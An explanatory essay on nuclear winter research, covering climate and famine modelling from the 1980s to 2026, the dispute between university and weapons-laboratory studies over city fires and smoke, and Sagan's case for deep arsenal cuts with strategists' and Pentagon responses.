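The fires were a fair test of Sagan's forecast and of the idea that sunlight would lift any large cloud of black smoke into the stratosphere, but they differed too much from a nuclear war to test nuclear winter well. Even if the wells had burned at the spring rate until November, they would have produced less than 1 million tonnes of soot, compared with the 180 million tonnes of smoke in the National Research Council's baseline. The wells also burned separately in open desert for months, whereas a nuclear war could set whole cities alight within hours or days, and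 the heat of a burning city might carry its smoke much higher.

Sagan had reason to be more careful, because the Los Alamos group had already found that small amounts of smoke behave differently from large ones. When the group simulated a release of 5 million tonnes of soot in July, the smoke heated the air too little to keep rain from washing it out, and only 7 percent was left after 40 days.

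## What later models and measurements show

The Los Alamos result suggested that a war producing only 5 million tonnes (5 Tg) of soot would hardly affect the climate. Two decades later, other scientists simulated the same amount with newer models, and much of the simulated soot stayed in the atmosphere for years.

### The revival of 2007

India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, which gave climate modellers a much smaller war to study. In *Climatic consequences of regional nuclear conflicts*, Robock, Oman and colleagues (2007) simulated a war in which each country explodes 50 Hiroshima-sized bombs over the other's cities. The 100 bombs together had less than 0.03 percent of the explosive energy in the world's arsenals. Alan Robock, a climate scientist at Rutgers University, wrote the paper with colleagues including Toon and Turco of the TTAPS group and Stenchikov, who had helped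 make the Soviet calculation of 1983.

In a companion paper, Toon and others estimated that about 5 Tg of soot would remain after rain removed some of it. They started from the number of people living under each bomb and the fuel per person, and assumed that each bomb would burn 13 square kilometres, as at Hiroshima. They halved the fuel figure because their data came from richer countries.

The new climate model coupled the atmosphere to an ocean, so the group could follow the cooling for ten years. In the simulation, the strong subtropical sun heated the smoke, which rose high into the stratosphere. The world cooled by about 1.25°C on average for several years and was still about 0.5°C colder than normal after a decade. The cooling was far smaller than in the 1980s studies of superpower wars, but it lasted longer. The 1.25°C drop was about two to three times the drop in the Northern Hemisphere's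 average temperature after the eruption of Tambora.

Robock, Oman and Stenchikov also modelled a war between the United States and Russia that put 150 Tg of soot into the upper atmosphere. In their model, the average global temperature fell by 7 to 8°C for several years and was still 4°C below normal after a decade. These averages include the oceans, so they look milder than the land temperatures that modellers reported in the 1980s. Coupe and colleagues repeated the 150 Tg case in 2019 with a more detailed model and again found freezing summers over much of the Northern Hemisphere.

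The 150 Tg figure is one choice from a wide range. In their 1990 reappraisal, the TTAPS group thought a full war between NATO and the Warsaw Pact could produce 20 to 290 Tg. Most later studies of a full-scale war simply used 150 Tg, and few looked at smaller amounts, according to *Unexpected land-surface warming following a low-to-moderate forcing hypothetical nuclear war* (Cheung, Kushner and colleagues, 2025).

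Publicity has sometimes failed to distinguish between the two wars. A University of Wisconsin press release by Barncard gives a drop of 13°F, or about 7°C, within a month of a war "between Russia and the United States or India and Pakistan". In all of these models, the 100-bomb war causes far less cooling than that.

### From cooling to famine

In 2022 Lili Xia of Rutgers and her colleagues published the most widely quoted famine estimates, in the journal *Nature Food*. They used climate simulations of six simulated wars to calculate the harvests of maize, rice, soybeans and wheat and the catch of sea fish. They worked out how many people each country could keep alive on 1,911 kilocalories a day, and counted everyone else as starving by the end of the second year.

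| Soot | War | Weapons | People without food |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 Tg | India and Pakistan | 100 of 15 kilotons | 255 million |
| 16 Tg | India and Pakistan | 250 of 15 kilotons | 926 million |
| 27 Tg | India and Pakistan | 250 of 50 kilotons | 1.4 billion |
| 37 Tg | India and Pakistan | 250 of 100 kilotons | 2.1 billion |
| 47 Tg | India and Pakistan | 500 of 100 kilotons | 2.5 billion |
| 150 Tg | United States and Russia | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 5.3 billion |

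To reach these totals, the group assumed that all international food trade stops and that people eat half of the grain now fed to animals, while the other half keeps some livestock alive. It also assumed that farmers do not switch to hardier crops or build greenhouses, and that nobody produces alternative foods such as seaweed on a large scale. Those assumptions make the estimated famine worse, but leaving out fallout, ultraviolet damage to crops and shortages of fuel and fertiliser makes it milder.

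The end of trade matters most in the smallest war. With 5 Tg of soot, crop calories fell by about 7 percent on average over five years. The world could probably absorb that loss if countries shared the remaining food, so most of the 255 million would starve because they live in countries that depend on imports. With 150 Tg, crop calories fell by around 90 percent in the third and fourth years, which is more than trade could make up for.

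The common claim that a war between India and Pakistan could kill more than 2 billion people comes from the two largest scenarios modeled. Both use 100-kiloton weapons, while India's largest test, in 1998, yielded about 50 kilotons at most. The larger scenario, with 47 Tg of soot, also involves 500 weapons. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that the two countries had about 350 between them in early 2025.

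### One war with two results

In *Multidecadal global cooling and unprecedented ozone loss following a regional nuclear conflict* (2014), Mills, Toon and colleagues simulated the 100-bomb war with the Community Earth System Model, which models the atmosphere, ocean, land and sea ice together. In the simulation, the world cooled by up to 1.6°C, and frost shortened the growing season by up to 40 days in the second to fifth years. The hot soot also destroyed 20 to 50 percent of the ozone over populated areas. Ozone loss had already been a fear in the 1970s, though from a different cause.

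In this model the soot took 8.7 years to fall to 37 percent of its original amount, compared with 4 to 6.5 years in earlier studies. The upper ocean lost so much heat that the cooling outlasted the soot. The season of the war had mattered a lot in 1980s models, but it made little difference here because the soot stayed up for years. Mills and colleagues got much the same result from runs starting in January and in May.

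Four years later a group at Los Alamos reached the opposite conclusion. In *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange*, Reisner, D'Angelo and colleagues (2018) simulated the same 100 bombs with the same climate model, and none of their runs produced a nuclear winter. The cooling stood out from normal variation only in the first five years.

Hess, a retired atmospheric scientist from Australia's Bureau of Meteorology, compared the two studies step by step in *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (2020) and found that the climate model could not explain the difference in their results. When the Los Alamos group gave the model the same soot at the same height as Mills had, it produced roughly the same long cooling. The groups disagreed about what happens before the climate model starts, when a city burns and its smoke rises.

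Mills's group took the 5 Tg of soot from Toon's estimate instead of simulating any fires, and placed it over India and Pakistan at heights of about 9 to 13.5 kilometres. They based these heights on simulations of the Hamburg firestorm of 1943 and of a large wildfire at Chisholm, Alberta, in 2001. The stratosphere starts at 16 to 19 kilometres in that region, but in the model sunlight heated the soot, and 60 to 70 percent of it rose into the stratosphere within about two weeks.

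Reisner's group at Los Alamos calculated the fire itself by simulating a 15-kiloton explosion over 100 square kilometres of suburban Atlanta. They set 400,000 points alight in the model and followed the fire for about 40 minutes. They assumed that all the carbon in the burned fuel turned into soot, which gave 3.7 Tg for the whole war. That is about three-quarters of the amount Mills used, so the difference in quantity explains only part of the gap. Most of the soot stayed below 9 kilometres, where rain removed 78 percent of it within two months.

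### How much there is to burn

A third group, at the Livermore weapons laboratory, tested how much the climate effect depends on the amount of fuel burned. Wagman and colleagues (2020), in *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange*, used one model for the smoke above each fire and another for the global climate. When the fires burned 10 kilograms of fuel per square metre, the soot soon left the air and the average climate did not change. When 100 fires burned 160 kilograms per square metre at the same time and resembled historical firestorms, soot reached the stratosphere and cooled the ground. ZME Science reports cooling of 1 to 1.5°C.

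The cooling that Wagman's group simulated was close to earlier estimates but did not last as long. The soot affected sunlight for about 4 years, compared with 8 to 15 in earlier studies. The group did not establish which amount of fuel was realistic for India and Pakistan.

The table compares the amounts of fuel in several studies. The Livermore and TTAPS figures are for fuel that burned, and the others are for fuel present.

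| Place or simulation | Fuel per square metre |
|---|---|
| Los Alamos simulation, area under the bomb | 1.4 kg |
| Los Alamos simulation, all 100 square kilometres | 9.1 kg |
| Livermore simulation, low case | 10 kg |
| TTAPS baseline, suburbs | 15 kg |
| Minimum for a firestorm, from the Second World War | 40 kg |
| TTAPS baseline, inner cities | 100 kg |
| Livermore simulation, high case | 160 kg |
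| Wood in Hamburg, depending on the block | 120 to 470 kg |
| Toon's estimate for the top 50 urban targets in India and Pakistan | 126 to 945 kg |

Robock, Toon and their colleague Charles Bardeen calculated the two Los Alamos figures in a criticism published in 2019, and objected that a suburb with so little fuel could not represent a crowded Asian city. The objection is strong because both figures are below even the TTAPS value for suburbs. But Toon's estimates are also open to doubt. The highest is more than nine times what TTAPS assumed for inner cities, and he derived it from population density and data from richer countries. Hess recommends surveying real buildings to find out what is in them.

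In *Reply to Comment by Robock et al* (2019), Reisner, Koo and colleagues reran their fire simulation with more fuel. Raising the fuel from 10 to 40 kilograms per square metre about doubled the soot. Raising it to 720 kilograms, 72 times the original amount, increased the soot only about sixfold. They concluded that a very intense fire uses up nearby oxygen faster than fresh air can replace it.

The Los Alamos group also said that its original estimate of 3.7 Tg was too high by a factor of 10 to 100, because real fires turn only a small part of their carbon into soot. If so, even the run with the most fuel would give only about 0.2 to 2 Tg for the whole war. But this correction came from measurements of burning vegetation, and city smoke is blacker, so the correction for a city could be smaller.

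### Whether a firestorm would form

A firestorm would carry smoke much higher than separate fires would. The wartime cases suggest that a firestorm needs enough fuel, at least 1.3 square kilometres on fire, half the buildings burning at once and wind below 3.6 metres per second. Hiroshima, with its mostly wooden houses, met these conditions. Nagasaki did not have a firestorm, probably because of its hills.

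Reisner's group accepted that its simulation had not produced a firestorm, but argued that a real attack would not produce one either. Indian and Pakistani cities consist mostly of concrete buildings, which burn poorly, and the blast would bury much of their contents under rubble, where fires smoulder for lack of air. This argument revived Kearny's dispute with the TTAPS group over rubble. Hess reports that Reisner's later simulations of 100-kiloton explosions over Los Angeles and Chicago did not produce a firestorm.

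These are reasons to doubt that 100 bombs would cause 100 firestorms, as Mills's scenario in effect assumes. They do not show that no firestorms would form, and Hess notes that researchers still need experiments to find out whether modern building materials will burn.

### How moisture lifts smoke

The height of the smoke also depends on the weather. As a plume rises, its water vapour condenses into cloud and releases heat, which pushes the plume higher. Reisner's group left this out and specified dry, stable air, which tends to hold smoke down. In their reply, they agreed that the effect needed more research but pointed out that the same clouds produce rain, which might remove more soot than the 20 percent Mills assumed.

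In *Upper Atmosphere Smoke Injection from Large Areal Fires*, Redfern, Lundquist and colleagues (2020) measured how much such conditions matter by simulating fires and changing one condition at a time. The fires had a radius of 2 kilometres, covering about the area a Hiroshima-sized bomb might burn. The fuel was 13 kilograms of logging waste per square metre, too little for a firestorm.

| Conditions | Smoke rising above 9 km |
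|---|---|
| Dry air, light wind | 9% |
| Dry air, strong wind | Less than 0.1% |
| Dry, stable air, light wind | 3% |
| Humid air (75%), light wind | 31% |

A fire with roughly as little fuel as the Los Alamos one could send ten times more smoke above 9 kilometres in humid air than in dry, stable air. Redfern's group also found that winds of up to 15 metres per second brought in enough oxygen to keep the fire burning. That weakens the Los Alamos argument about oxygen for moderate amounts of fuel, but not for the much larger amounts in a dense city. The model did not include the direct removal of smoke by rain, so its result for humid air may be too high.

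In 2022 Tarshish and Romps, of the University of California, Berkeley, reported that a firestorm's plume can reach the stratosphere because of the heat from condensing water. If they are right, the Los Alamos study's result was largely due to the dry air in its model. The amount of fuel and the chance of a firestorm would still be in dispute.

### Smoke from wildfires

Since 2017, satellites have observed large amounts of wildfire smoke in the stratosphere. That August, fires in British Columbia created thunderclouds that carried smoke to about 12 kilometres. Pengfei Yu and colleagues, including Toon and Robock, reported in *Science* in 2019 that the smoke then climbed to 23 kilometres within two months because sunlight heated the soot in it. Satellites could detect the smoke for more than eight months.

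In 2017, sunlight heated smoke from Canadian wildfires and lifted it high into the stratosphere, so modellers had now seen this happen in the real atmosphere. Sagan had wrongly expected the same of the Kuwait oil fires, but the Canadian smoke started much nearer the stratosphere. It also disappeared about 40 percent sooner than a standard model predicted, apparently because ozone broke down its organic part. Models without this chemistry may overestimate how long smoke stays up, although soot is harder to break down.

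Wildfires provide little evidence about the size of the cooling. Cheung and colleagues cite an estimate that the Australian fires of 2019 put 0.9 Tg of smoke into the stratosphere, but only 2.5 percent of it, about 0.02 Tg, was soot. The India–Pakistan studies use 5 Tg of soot, more than 200 times as much. Reisner's group had cited large forest fires as evidence that a limited war would probably not cool the planet much. The comparison is weak because those fires produced so little soot and because they don't show how much a burning city would send up.

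### Do the results divide by institution?

Ross argues that the results differ between university scientists and the weapons laboratories. The dispute between Robock's and Reisner's groups fits this pattern, and a weapons laboratory might have reasons to prefer a result that leaves its weapons usable.

Two findings would be hard to explain if the laboratories' interests determined their results. Livermore designs nuclear weapons, and the National Nuclear Security Administration, the US agency responsible for the weapons, helped to fund both the Livermore and the Los Alamos studies. Yet Wagman's group at Livermore found marked cooling when it assumed fires like the historical firestorms. Malone's group had also worked at Los Alamos when it calculated a severe cooling in 1986.

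An institution can still influence a study through its inputs. Hess writes that Reisner's group chose Atlanta partly because data were available and partly because a weapons laboratory was reluctant to name a foreign city as a target. Atlanta gave the simulation much less fuel than a dense city would have. Many of the university papers share authors and the same 5 Tg estimate. Toon helped produce that estimate and co-authored Mills's and Redfern's papers. Several studies that assume 5 Tg are therefore not independent evidence that a war would produce that amount.

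Ross's division is a useful guide to the assumptions each group tends to start from, but not to which assumptions are right. In Wagman's two cases, a single laboratory obtained both results by changing the fuel it assumed.

### The National Academies report of 2025

Congress ordered an independent review of the subject in the defence authorisation act for 2021, and the National Academies published it in June 2025. The committee examined classified information on the smoke calculations before it wrote the public report. It divided the path from war to social harm into six stages:

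1. the choice of targets and the effects of the weapons
2. the fires and what they give off
3. the rise, spread and chemistry of the smoke
4. the response of the climate, oceans and ozone layer
5. the effects on ecosystems
6. the effects on society and the economy

The committee judged that scientists can simulate the climate fairly reliably. It thought the largest uncertainties were in the fires and their emissions, and in the later effects on food, other natural resources and society. In the mid-1980s, by contrast, much of the argument was about winds, oceans and infrared radiation. The committee's judgment is consistent with Hess's comparison of Mills and Reisner.

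The committee found that many earlier studies assumed wars with tens of thousands of powerful warheads, which no longer exist in such numbers. It proposed four scenarios for future work: 2,000 warheads, 400 warheads, 150 warheads and a single explosion. These scenarios assume that countries would use about half of their weapons and keep the rest in reserve. The largest has fewer than half the 4,400 weapons in Xia's 150 Tg case, so that case now looks more like an upper bound than a typical superpower war.

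The report does not settle the dispute over nuclear winter. The committee ran no models and did not estimate the cooling from any of its four war scenarios. It also left out radioactive fallout, which was outside its instructions.

The National Academies' main recommendation was a series of model comparisons, in which several groups run the same inputs through their own models. For example, the Los Alamos and Livermore groups could simulate the same city with the same fuel and weather. Climate scientists have used this method for decades to find out how much of a result comes from the choice of model. The National Academies want separate comparisons for fires, smoke plumes, climate, crops and other stages. The highest and lowest plausible results from each stage would be used as inputs to the next. The committee did not say which comparison should come first.

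Cheung and colleagues have since shown why a single climate model isn't enough. They simulated 12 to 24 Tg of soot over the United States and Russia with a Canadian model that nobody had used to study nuclear war before. In the 12 Tg case, no more than 2 Tg was ever above about 15 kilometres, and the rest mostly disappeared within a year. The simulated world warmed by about 0.4°C in the first summer, then cooled mildly for a long time.

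The warming came partly from the hot, sooty air heating the ground below. Singer had said this effect might cancel the cooling, and in this model it did so for one season. The result needs checking because the model has a crude stratosphere, the group ran the 12 Tg case only three times, and the paper was still a preprint.

### New studies and the UN panel

Research published in 2026 mostly extends the later stages of the chain. In the preprint *Nuclear Conflict in Eastern Europe*, Ranjithkumar, Jones and Haywood (2026) simulated a war on the Ukraine-Russia border that put 5 Tg of soot into the stratosphere. In the simulation, the Northern Hemisphere cooled by about 1°C in the first year, with drops of 5°C in Russia and 4°C in the United States. Their university, Exeter, announced the results in *Nuclear war at Ukraine-Russia border could trigger years of global climate disruption* as the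 possible effect of "even a small-scale nuclear conflict".

The 5 Tg of soot is an assumption, and it is harder to defend here than in South Asia because Toon's figure was for attacks on some of the most crowded cities in the world, while the Exeter study describes a war along a front line. The study's supplement estimates that the whole border region, with about 30 million people, contains 210 to 450 million tonnes of fuel. If 1.1 to 3.6 percent of burned material became smoke, as TTAPS assumed, at least 30 percent of that fuel would have to burn to produce 5 Tg. But 100 bombs, each burning 13 square kilometres, would burn only about 0.2 percent of the region's area. The study is therefore better evidence for the effects of 5 Tg of soot at that latitude than for the effects of such a war.

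*Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (Xu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) also started from assumed amounts of soot, using existing simulations of 5 and 150 Tg to estimate skin cancer deaths. In the smaller war, the soot damages the ozone layer but lets most sunlight through, so more ultraviolet light reaches the ground. The group calculated 5,300 to 9,800 extra deaths in the first 10 to 15 years and about 21,000 to 75,000 over a century.

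With 150 Tg, the soot at first blocks about 90 percent of the most harmful ultraviolet light. This light rises above normal only after about seven years, when much of the soot has gone but the ozone has not recovered, so the group calculated 8,500 fewer skin cancer deaths over 15 years. That number has little practical meaning because the calculation keeps the world's population constant, leaving out deaths from the war and famine. In Xia's own famine study, most of humanity starves in this case.

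The smaller war's 75,000 extra skin cancer deaths over a century, which the paper's summary describes as "massive", would be an increase of about 1 percent over the group's baseline of about 72,000 deaths a year. Damage to crops and wild plants, which the group did not calculate, could matter more. *Tropical Small-Scale Nuclear War Fire Emissions Cause Greater Ozone Depletion*, a conference abstract by Zhuo, Pausata and colleagues (2026), reports that a small war in the tropics could destroy more ozone than a larger one further north.

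The United Nations is preparing its first study of the subject since 1988. In December 2024 the General Assembly voted to set up an independent scientific panel on the effects of nuclear war, with France, Russia and Britain voting against. The Secretary-General appointed its 21 members in July 2025, and they are due to report in 2027. They are to study the effects on climate, public health, farming and ecosystems, as well as the radioactive fallout that the National Academies left out.

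Other scientists are working on the same questions as the panel. Pugwash, an international organisation of scientists, helped to hold a workshop in Stockholm in June 2026 on how research on nuclear war can inform policy. Its *The Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026) collects papers from the workshop.

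## Sagan's case for smaller arsenals and Washington's answer

Scientists who study nuclear war are still working out how their results should inform policy, but Sagan was already arguing in *Foreign Affairs* in the winter of 1983 that the nuclear powers should cut their strategic arsenals by more than 90 percent. The US Defense Department came to accept that a nuclear winter was possible, but concluded that its strategy did not need to change.

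### The argument in *Foreign Affairs*

Sagan's case comes down to five premises:

1. A war that used more than roughly 500 to 2,000 warheads could set off a climatic catastrophe.
2. The superpowers had far more than that, about 18,000 strategic warheads.
3. No promise or technical safeguard could guarantee that nobody would ever use them.
4. A first strike large enough to disarm the other side would also cross the threshold, so it would ruin the attacker.
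5. Arsenals below the threshold would still deter an attack.

Sagan concluded that the nuclear powers should bring their combined arsenals below the threshold for nuclear winter. That meant removing between 89 and 97 percent of their 18,000 warheads. He estimated that the United States had passed the threshold around 1953 and the Soviet Union around 1966.

Sagan compared plans that politicians were already discussing. Under the "build-down", each side would have to give up other warheads for every one it put on a modernised missile. At the pace he assumed, the two arsenals would not fall below the threshold until about 2020, which he thought too slow. "Deep cuts", starting with a rapid halving, could bring them below it by 2000.

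The third premise gives the argument much of its force. Deterrence works only if leaders, officers and warning systems behave as planned for as long as the weapons exist. Sagan wrote that he would "far rather have a world in which the climatic catastrophe cannot happen", whoever was in charge.

### If the threshold is gradual

Later researchers found little support for a sharp threshold, and Sagan did not insist on a precise number. He shaded a transition zone on his chart of the arsenals and explained in a note that the zone's limits were uncertain and depended on the choice of targets.

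The case for deep cuts still holds if the effects increase gradually. In Thompson's 1985 simulations, each addition of smoke caused less cooling than the one before. If the amount of smoke roughly follows the number of warheads used, modest cuts in very large arsenals would do little to reduce the cooling. Most of the benefit would come from the last reductions, which are also the hardest to negotiate.

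Sagan's argument can no longer guarantee that a smaller arsenal would be safe. In Xia's famine study, a war with 500 weapons of 100 kilotons left 2.5 billion people without food, and 500 is the bottom of Sagan's range. If the Los Alamos group is right about how cities burn, the effects of such a war could be much milder. The safe number of weapons might therefore be well below or well above Sagan's range. Sagan advised governments to assume a threshold below the low end, which is a sensible precaution but gives negotiators no definite number to aim for.

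### Smaller arsenals and cities

The effect on the climate depends more on how many cities burn than on how many warheads explode. A country with thousands of warheads can threaten silos, airfields and command posts as well as cities. With a few hundred, it may have to choose among them, and Scouras and colleagues expect that a country relying on the threat to destroy cities would drop cities from its target list last.

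Suppose a country aims 500 of its 9,000 warheads at cities. If it cuts its arsenal to 500 and aims them all at cities, its planned attack on cities is as large as before. Scouras and colleagues add that countries might fit larger warheads to make up for having fewer.

Sagan considered about a thousand warheads ample for deterrence, yet the 100-megaton war in the TTAPS study, which he co-wrote, used exactly a thousand, all on city centres. He allowed that his range for the threshold might be somewhat too high for explosions above cities, and he wanted yields limited as arsenals approached it.

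Deep cuts would still help by limiting the number of cities a war could burn and preventing many of the attacks on military targets that could set nearby towns on fire. But the amount of smoke would probably shrink by a smaller proportion than the number of warheads.

### The self-defeating first strike

Sagan estimated that a disarming attack would take between 2,200 and 4,500 warheads, with two or three for each target. The United States had about 1,050 land-based strategic missiles and the Soviet Union about 1,400, and each side also had dozens of bomber bases, ports and command centres. Sagan called such an attack "tantamount to national suicide", even if the other side never fired back.

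This claim later became known as self-assured destruction. The name plays on "mutual assured destruction", the Cold War term for each superpower's ability to destroy the other even after being attacked.

The claim is weakest for attacks on isolated silos, which would raise dust but little smoke. Sagan replied that many other military targets, especially in Europe and Asia, lay close enough to cities or forests to start major fires. Striking those targets would therefore create a real risk, though not a certainty, of self-destruction.

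To be deterred, an attacker also has to know about the danger and believe in it. Sagan compared the arsenals to a "Doomsday Machine", a device that destroys everyone if anyone attacks, and noted that it deters nobody who is unaware of it. He hoped publicity would make a first strike less likely.

This premise is in tension with his conclusion, because if large arsenals make a first strike suicidal, cutting them below the threshold removes that deterrent. Sagan saw the difficulty and wrote that reductions would have to overcome "a new source of reluctance", because an attacker could destroy almost all the remaining silos without risking a nuclear winter. He proposed that both sides keep a force the other could not destroy, in practice mainly submarines, so deterrence would again depend on the threat of retaliation.

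He also considered an attacker who stayed below the threshold, hoping that the victim would be afraid to cross it by retaliating. He thought this too risky because the victim could strike a few key cities immediately, or wait some months for the smoke to clear and then retaliate on a large scale.

### The strategists' replies

One reply was that deep cuts might make war more likely. NATO relied on nuclear weapons partly because its members believed Soviet conventional forces in Europe were much stronger than their own. Scouras and colleagues argue that such cuts could encourage a conventional attack, which might then become nuclear.

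Cheating would also matter more with smaller arsenals. Hiding 200 warheads changes little when each side has 9,000, but if each is supposed to have 250, a country that hides 200 has almost twice as many as its rival. Sagan thought satellites and similar methods could verify the early and middle stages of a reduction, but he accepted that the later stages would need more safeguards.

Other strategists thought the prospect of a nuclear winter would itself help keep the peace. In *Nuclear Winter, Nuclear Strategy, Nuclear Risk* (2023), Scouras, Ice and Proper set out the reasoning. A nuclear winter would make war worse for everyone, so leaders on all sides would be more afraid to attack. On this view, large arsenals are safer than people had thought, and cutting them would give up an advantage. But leaders already feared losing their cities, so a further catastrophe might add little to their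 caution.

Publicising the danger could also undermine a country's threat to retaliate. If the Soviet Union believed that American leaders feared a nuclear winter, it might expect them to hold back after an attack. Scouras and colleagues conclude that each side gains if only the other fears a nuclear winter. They add that even a shared fear could backfire. If both sides felt sure that neither would let a small nuclear war grow, they might be less afraid of starting one.

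These last two replies imply opposite effects on deterrence. The prospect of a nuclear winter strengthens deterrence if both sides believe in that prospect, but weakens deterrence if only one side does. Strategists therefore had to judge what the other government believed as well as how the smoke would affect the climate.

#### The effect on NATO

In January 1985, Jeremiah Gertler wrote a paper on the consequences of nuclear winter for NATO (described in Malhotra and Jaworek, 2023, *Global Effects of Nuclear Conflict*). Gertler was an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation with close ties to the US military. The United States had promised to defend its allies with nuclear weapons if necessary, a policy known as extended deterrence. If a nuclear war in Europe would also bring cold and darkness to America, Europeans might doubt that promise. Gertler warned of an "unprecedented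 crisis of confidence within the NATO alliance".

He also thought the promise could weaken if people on both sides of the Atlantic decided that Europe no longer needed American protection, because the British or French arsenal might be able to cause a nuclear winter alone. Short-range battlefield weapons would also lose their special status if any nuclear explosion could start a chain of events with global effects. That claim is too strong for a single small weapon, but it makes sense if leaders expect a small war to escalate.

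Gertler found it "disturbing" that some commentators saw no serious policy implications in nuclear winter. His paper is one analyst's work, so it is better evidence of the arguments people were making than of what senior officials believed.

#### Changing targets and yields

Gertler proposed that in a nuclear war the United States avoid striking cities and forests, use smaller and more accurate weapons, and replace some nuclear weapons with conventional ones. He also wanted the president to know how each explosion would likely affect the United States before giving an order.

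Sagan had already examined similar ideas. He doubted anyone could verify a treaty against targeting cities, because a missile crew could change the coordinates within an hour of an inspection. He thought a symbolic agreement might still have merit. A government could also take cities off its own target list without a treaty, but this would not change the other side's list.

Small warheads that burrow into the ground before exploding looked more promising. A one-kiloton explosion two to three metres down would dig a crater about 60 metres wide, enough to destroy a missile silo if the warhead landed accurately. Sagan thought that even several thousand such explosions might not cause a nuclear winter. But for that reason he called the burrowing warhead "the perfect post-TTAPS first-strike weapon". While the two sides were switching to these warheads, each would have enough of them to alarm the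 other and would still have enough old weapons to cause a nuclear winter.

#### People who already expected the worst

John Ahearne, vice president of the research institute Resources for the Future, argued that a person's response to nuclear winter depended on their earlier views. In an article for Resources, based on a talk to a National Academy of Sciences symposium in March 1985, he suggested that most people who had thought about nuclear war already considered it a disaster for several countries. Their governments made preventing it their highest priority, so the new finding would not change their basic policies.

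Ahearne expected nuclear winter to matter most to countries that had hoped to stay out of the war, such as India, Brazil and Australia. One study he cited projected freezing temperatures in India 15 days after a July war. At the same symposium, the geographer Gilbert White pointed out that a single day of freezing temperatures could destroy Japan's rice crop. Most of these countries had no nuclear weapons to cut, so they could only put pressure on those that did.

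### Weighing the harm against the chance of war

None of these replies requires the climate science to be wrong. Sagan wanted to reduce the harm a war would do, while his critics worried about making a war more likely. An example with made-up numbers shows how the harm and the likelihood are connected.

Suppose that a nuclear war kills 0.5 billion people directly and that a nuclear winter would kill another 3 billion. With large arsenals, the chance that a war causes a winter is 50 percent. Deep cuts lower it to 10 percent. The expected deaths per war, meaning the average over many such wars, are:

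- large arsenals: 0.5 + (50% × 3) = 2.0 billion
- small arsenals: 0.5 + (10% × 3) = 0.8 billion

Suppose the chance of war over some period is 1 percent with large arsenals. Expected deaths are then 1 percent of 2.0 billion, or 20 million. With small arsenals, expected deaths reach 20 million when the chance of war is 2.5 percent. The cuts therefore save lives on average unless they raise the chance of war above 2.5 percent.

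The limit depends heavily on the assumptions. In the table, only the chance of a winter varies, while the death tolls from the war itself and from a winter stay the same.

| Chance that a war causes a winter | Expected deaths per war, large arsenals | Expected deaths per war, small arsenals | Cuts stop paying if the chance of war exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls from 50% to 10% | 2.0 billion | 0.8 billion | 2.5% |
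| Falls from 20% to 10%, because a winter was less likely to begin with | 1.1 billion | 0.8 billion | 1.4% |
| Falls from 50% to 40%, because small arsenals aim at cities | 2.0 billion | 1.7 billion | 1.2% |

The dispute over Sagan's proposed cuts was about deterrence as well as climate. Someone could accept his climate science but oppose the cuts because they expected the chance of war to triple, or doubt the science but support the cuts because they expected that chance to stay the same or fall. Atmospheric scientists had no special knowledge of deterrence, and strategists had no way to measure it. *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk* (Scouras, 2019) describes both the likelihood and the consequences of nuclear war as highly uncertain.

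Sagan would have objected that the example counts only people alive at the time. He estimated that human extinction would prevent the lives of about 500 trillion future people, which made it a million times worse than a war that killed hundreds of millions. Scouras rejects the claim that nuclear war threatens human existence. But if one nuclear winter in a thousand did end humanity, future people would dominate the totals, and the limit in the main example would rise from 2.5 to about 5 percent. It could not go higher, because the cuts make a winter only five times less likely. Even someone who gives extinction enormous weight must ask how the cuts would affect the chance of war.

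### Studies and hearings

In September 1982, before most Americans had heard of nuclear winter, a House subcommittee held a hearing in response to Crutzen and Birks's paper. According to Scouras and colleagues, the government was also supporting a National Academy of Sciences study and work at the Livermore laboratory before the TTAPS results became public.

Malhotra and Jaworek instead write that the Pentagon commissioned the Academy and Livermore studies after the *Science* paper of December 1983. The earlier date seems right for the Academy, since Sagan's essay already mentions its panel. The government may have expanded existing work at Livermore.

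Malhotra and Jaworek report that Pentagon specialists admitted "with chagrin" that they had never considered the soot from burning cities. Scouras and colleagues think this embarrassment turned into resentment and then scepticism for some officials.

Although Teller had helped to found Livermore, its scientists wrote in a report on the first three months of 1984 that they had "qualitatively confirmed the conclusions" of TTAPS. They listed uncertainties that needed more work, but added that these should not detract from the credit the TTAPS group deserved.

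Sagan, other scientists and some of their critics testified to the government in May and June 1984, and House committees held further hearings that September and in March 1985. Richard Perle, the assistant secretary of defence for international security policy, appeared at the March hearing. The Senate Armed Services Committee spent two days on the subject in October 1985.

The government also paid for much of the science. The Pentagon's Defense Nuclear Agency funded Thompson's 1985 simulations, the Department of Energy funded Malone's work at Los Alamos, and the National Science Foundation funded Covey's group. Some of this research weakened the original claims, but Malone's group found severe cooling, so it seems unlikely that the officials funding the work wanted to suppress the subject.

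### The Pentagon reports and missile defence

Congress required the secretary of defence, Caspar Weinberger, to review the science and its implications for policy. In his report of March 1985 he stressed the uncertainties but treated the climatic effects as a real possibility. He concluded that these effects "only strengthen the basic imperative" of American policy, which was to prevent nuclear war, and that the existing strategy of deterrence was "fundamentally sound".

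Weinberger also rejected the idea that fear of a nuclear winter would restrain the Soviet Union enough for the United States to relax. He wrote that "we cannot lower our standards for deterrence because of any such hope". This was consistent with his wider position, since it would have been rash to rely on the Soviet leaders' fear of the climatic danger if nobody could be sure how they understood it.

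His report was much weaker on what the United States should do if deterrence failed. Some members of Congress complained that he had avoided discussing the effects on military operations and on living things. Malhotra and Jaworek write that even Reagan's science adviser, George Keyworth, called the report "mostly mush". Congress asked for a fuller report.

The Pentagon's second report, delivered in March 1986, called for rapid modernisation of Western weapons. Malhotra and Jaworek describe it as largely a restatement of the first, with support from Teller's criticism of TTAPS. They argue that officials used the uncertainty as a reason to keep existing policy rather than to do more research. They wrote for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which works to reduce nuclear dangers. Their criticism is fair about strategy but less fair about research, since the Pentagon had funded some of the main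 studies.

Drawing on work by the historian Simone Turchetti, they make the more serious charge that NATO began to exclude research on the effects of nuclear war from its science funding. The alliance also supported conferences at Erice in Sicily where Teller and others played down the environmental consequences. If this account is right, some officials not only doubted the research but tried to limit it.

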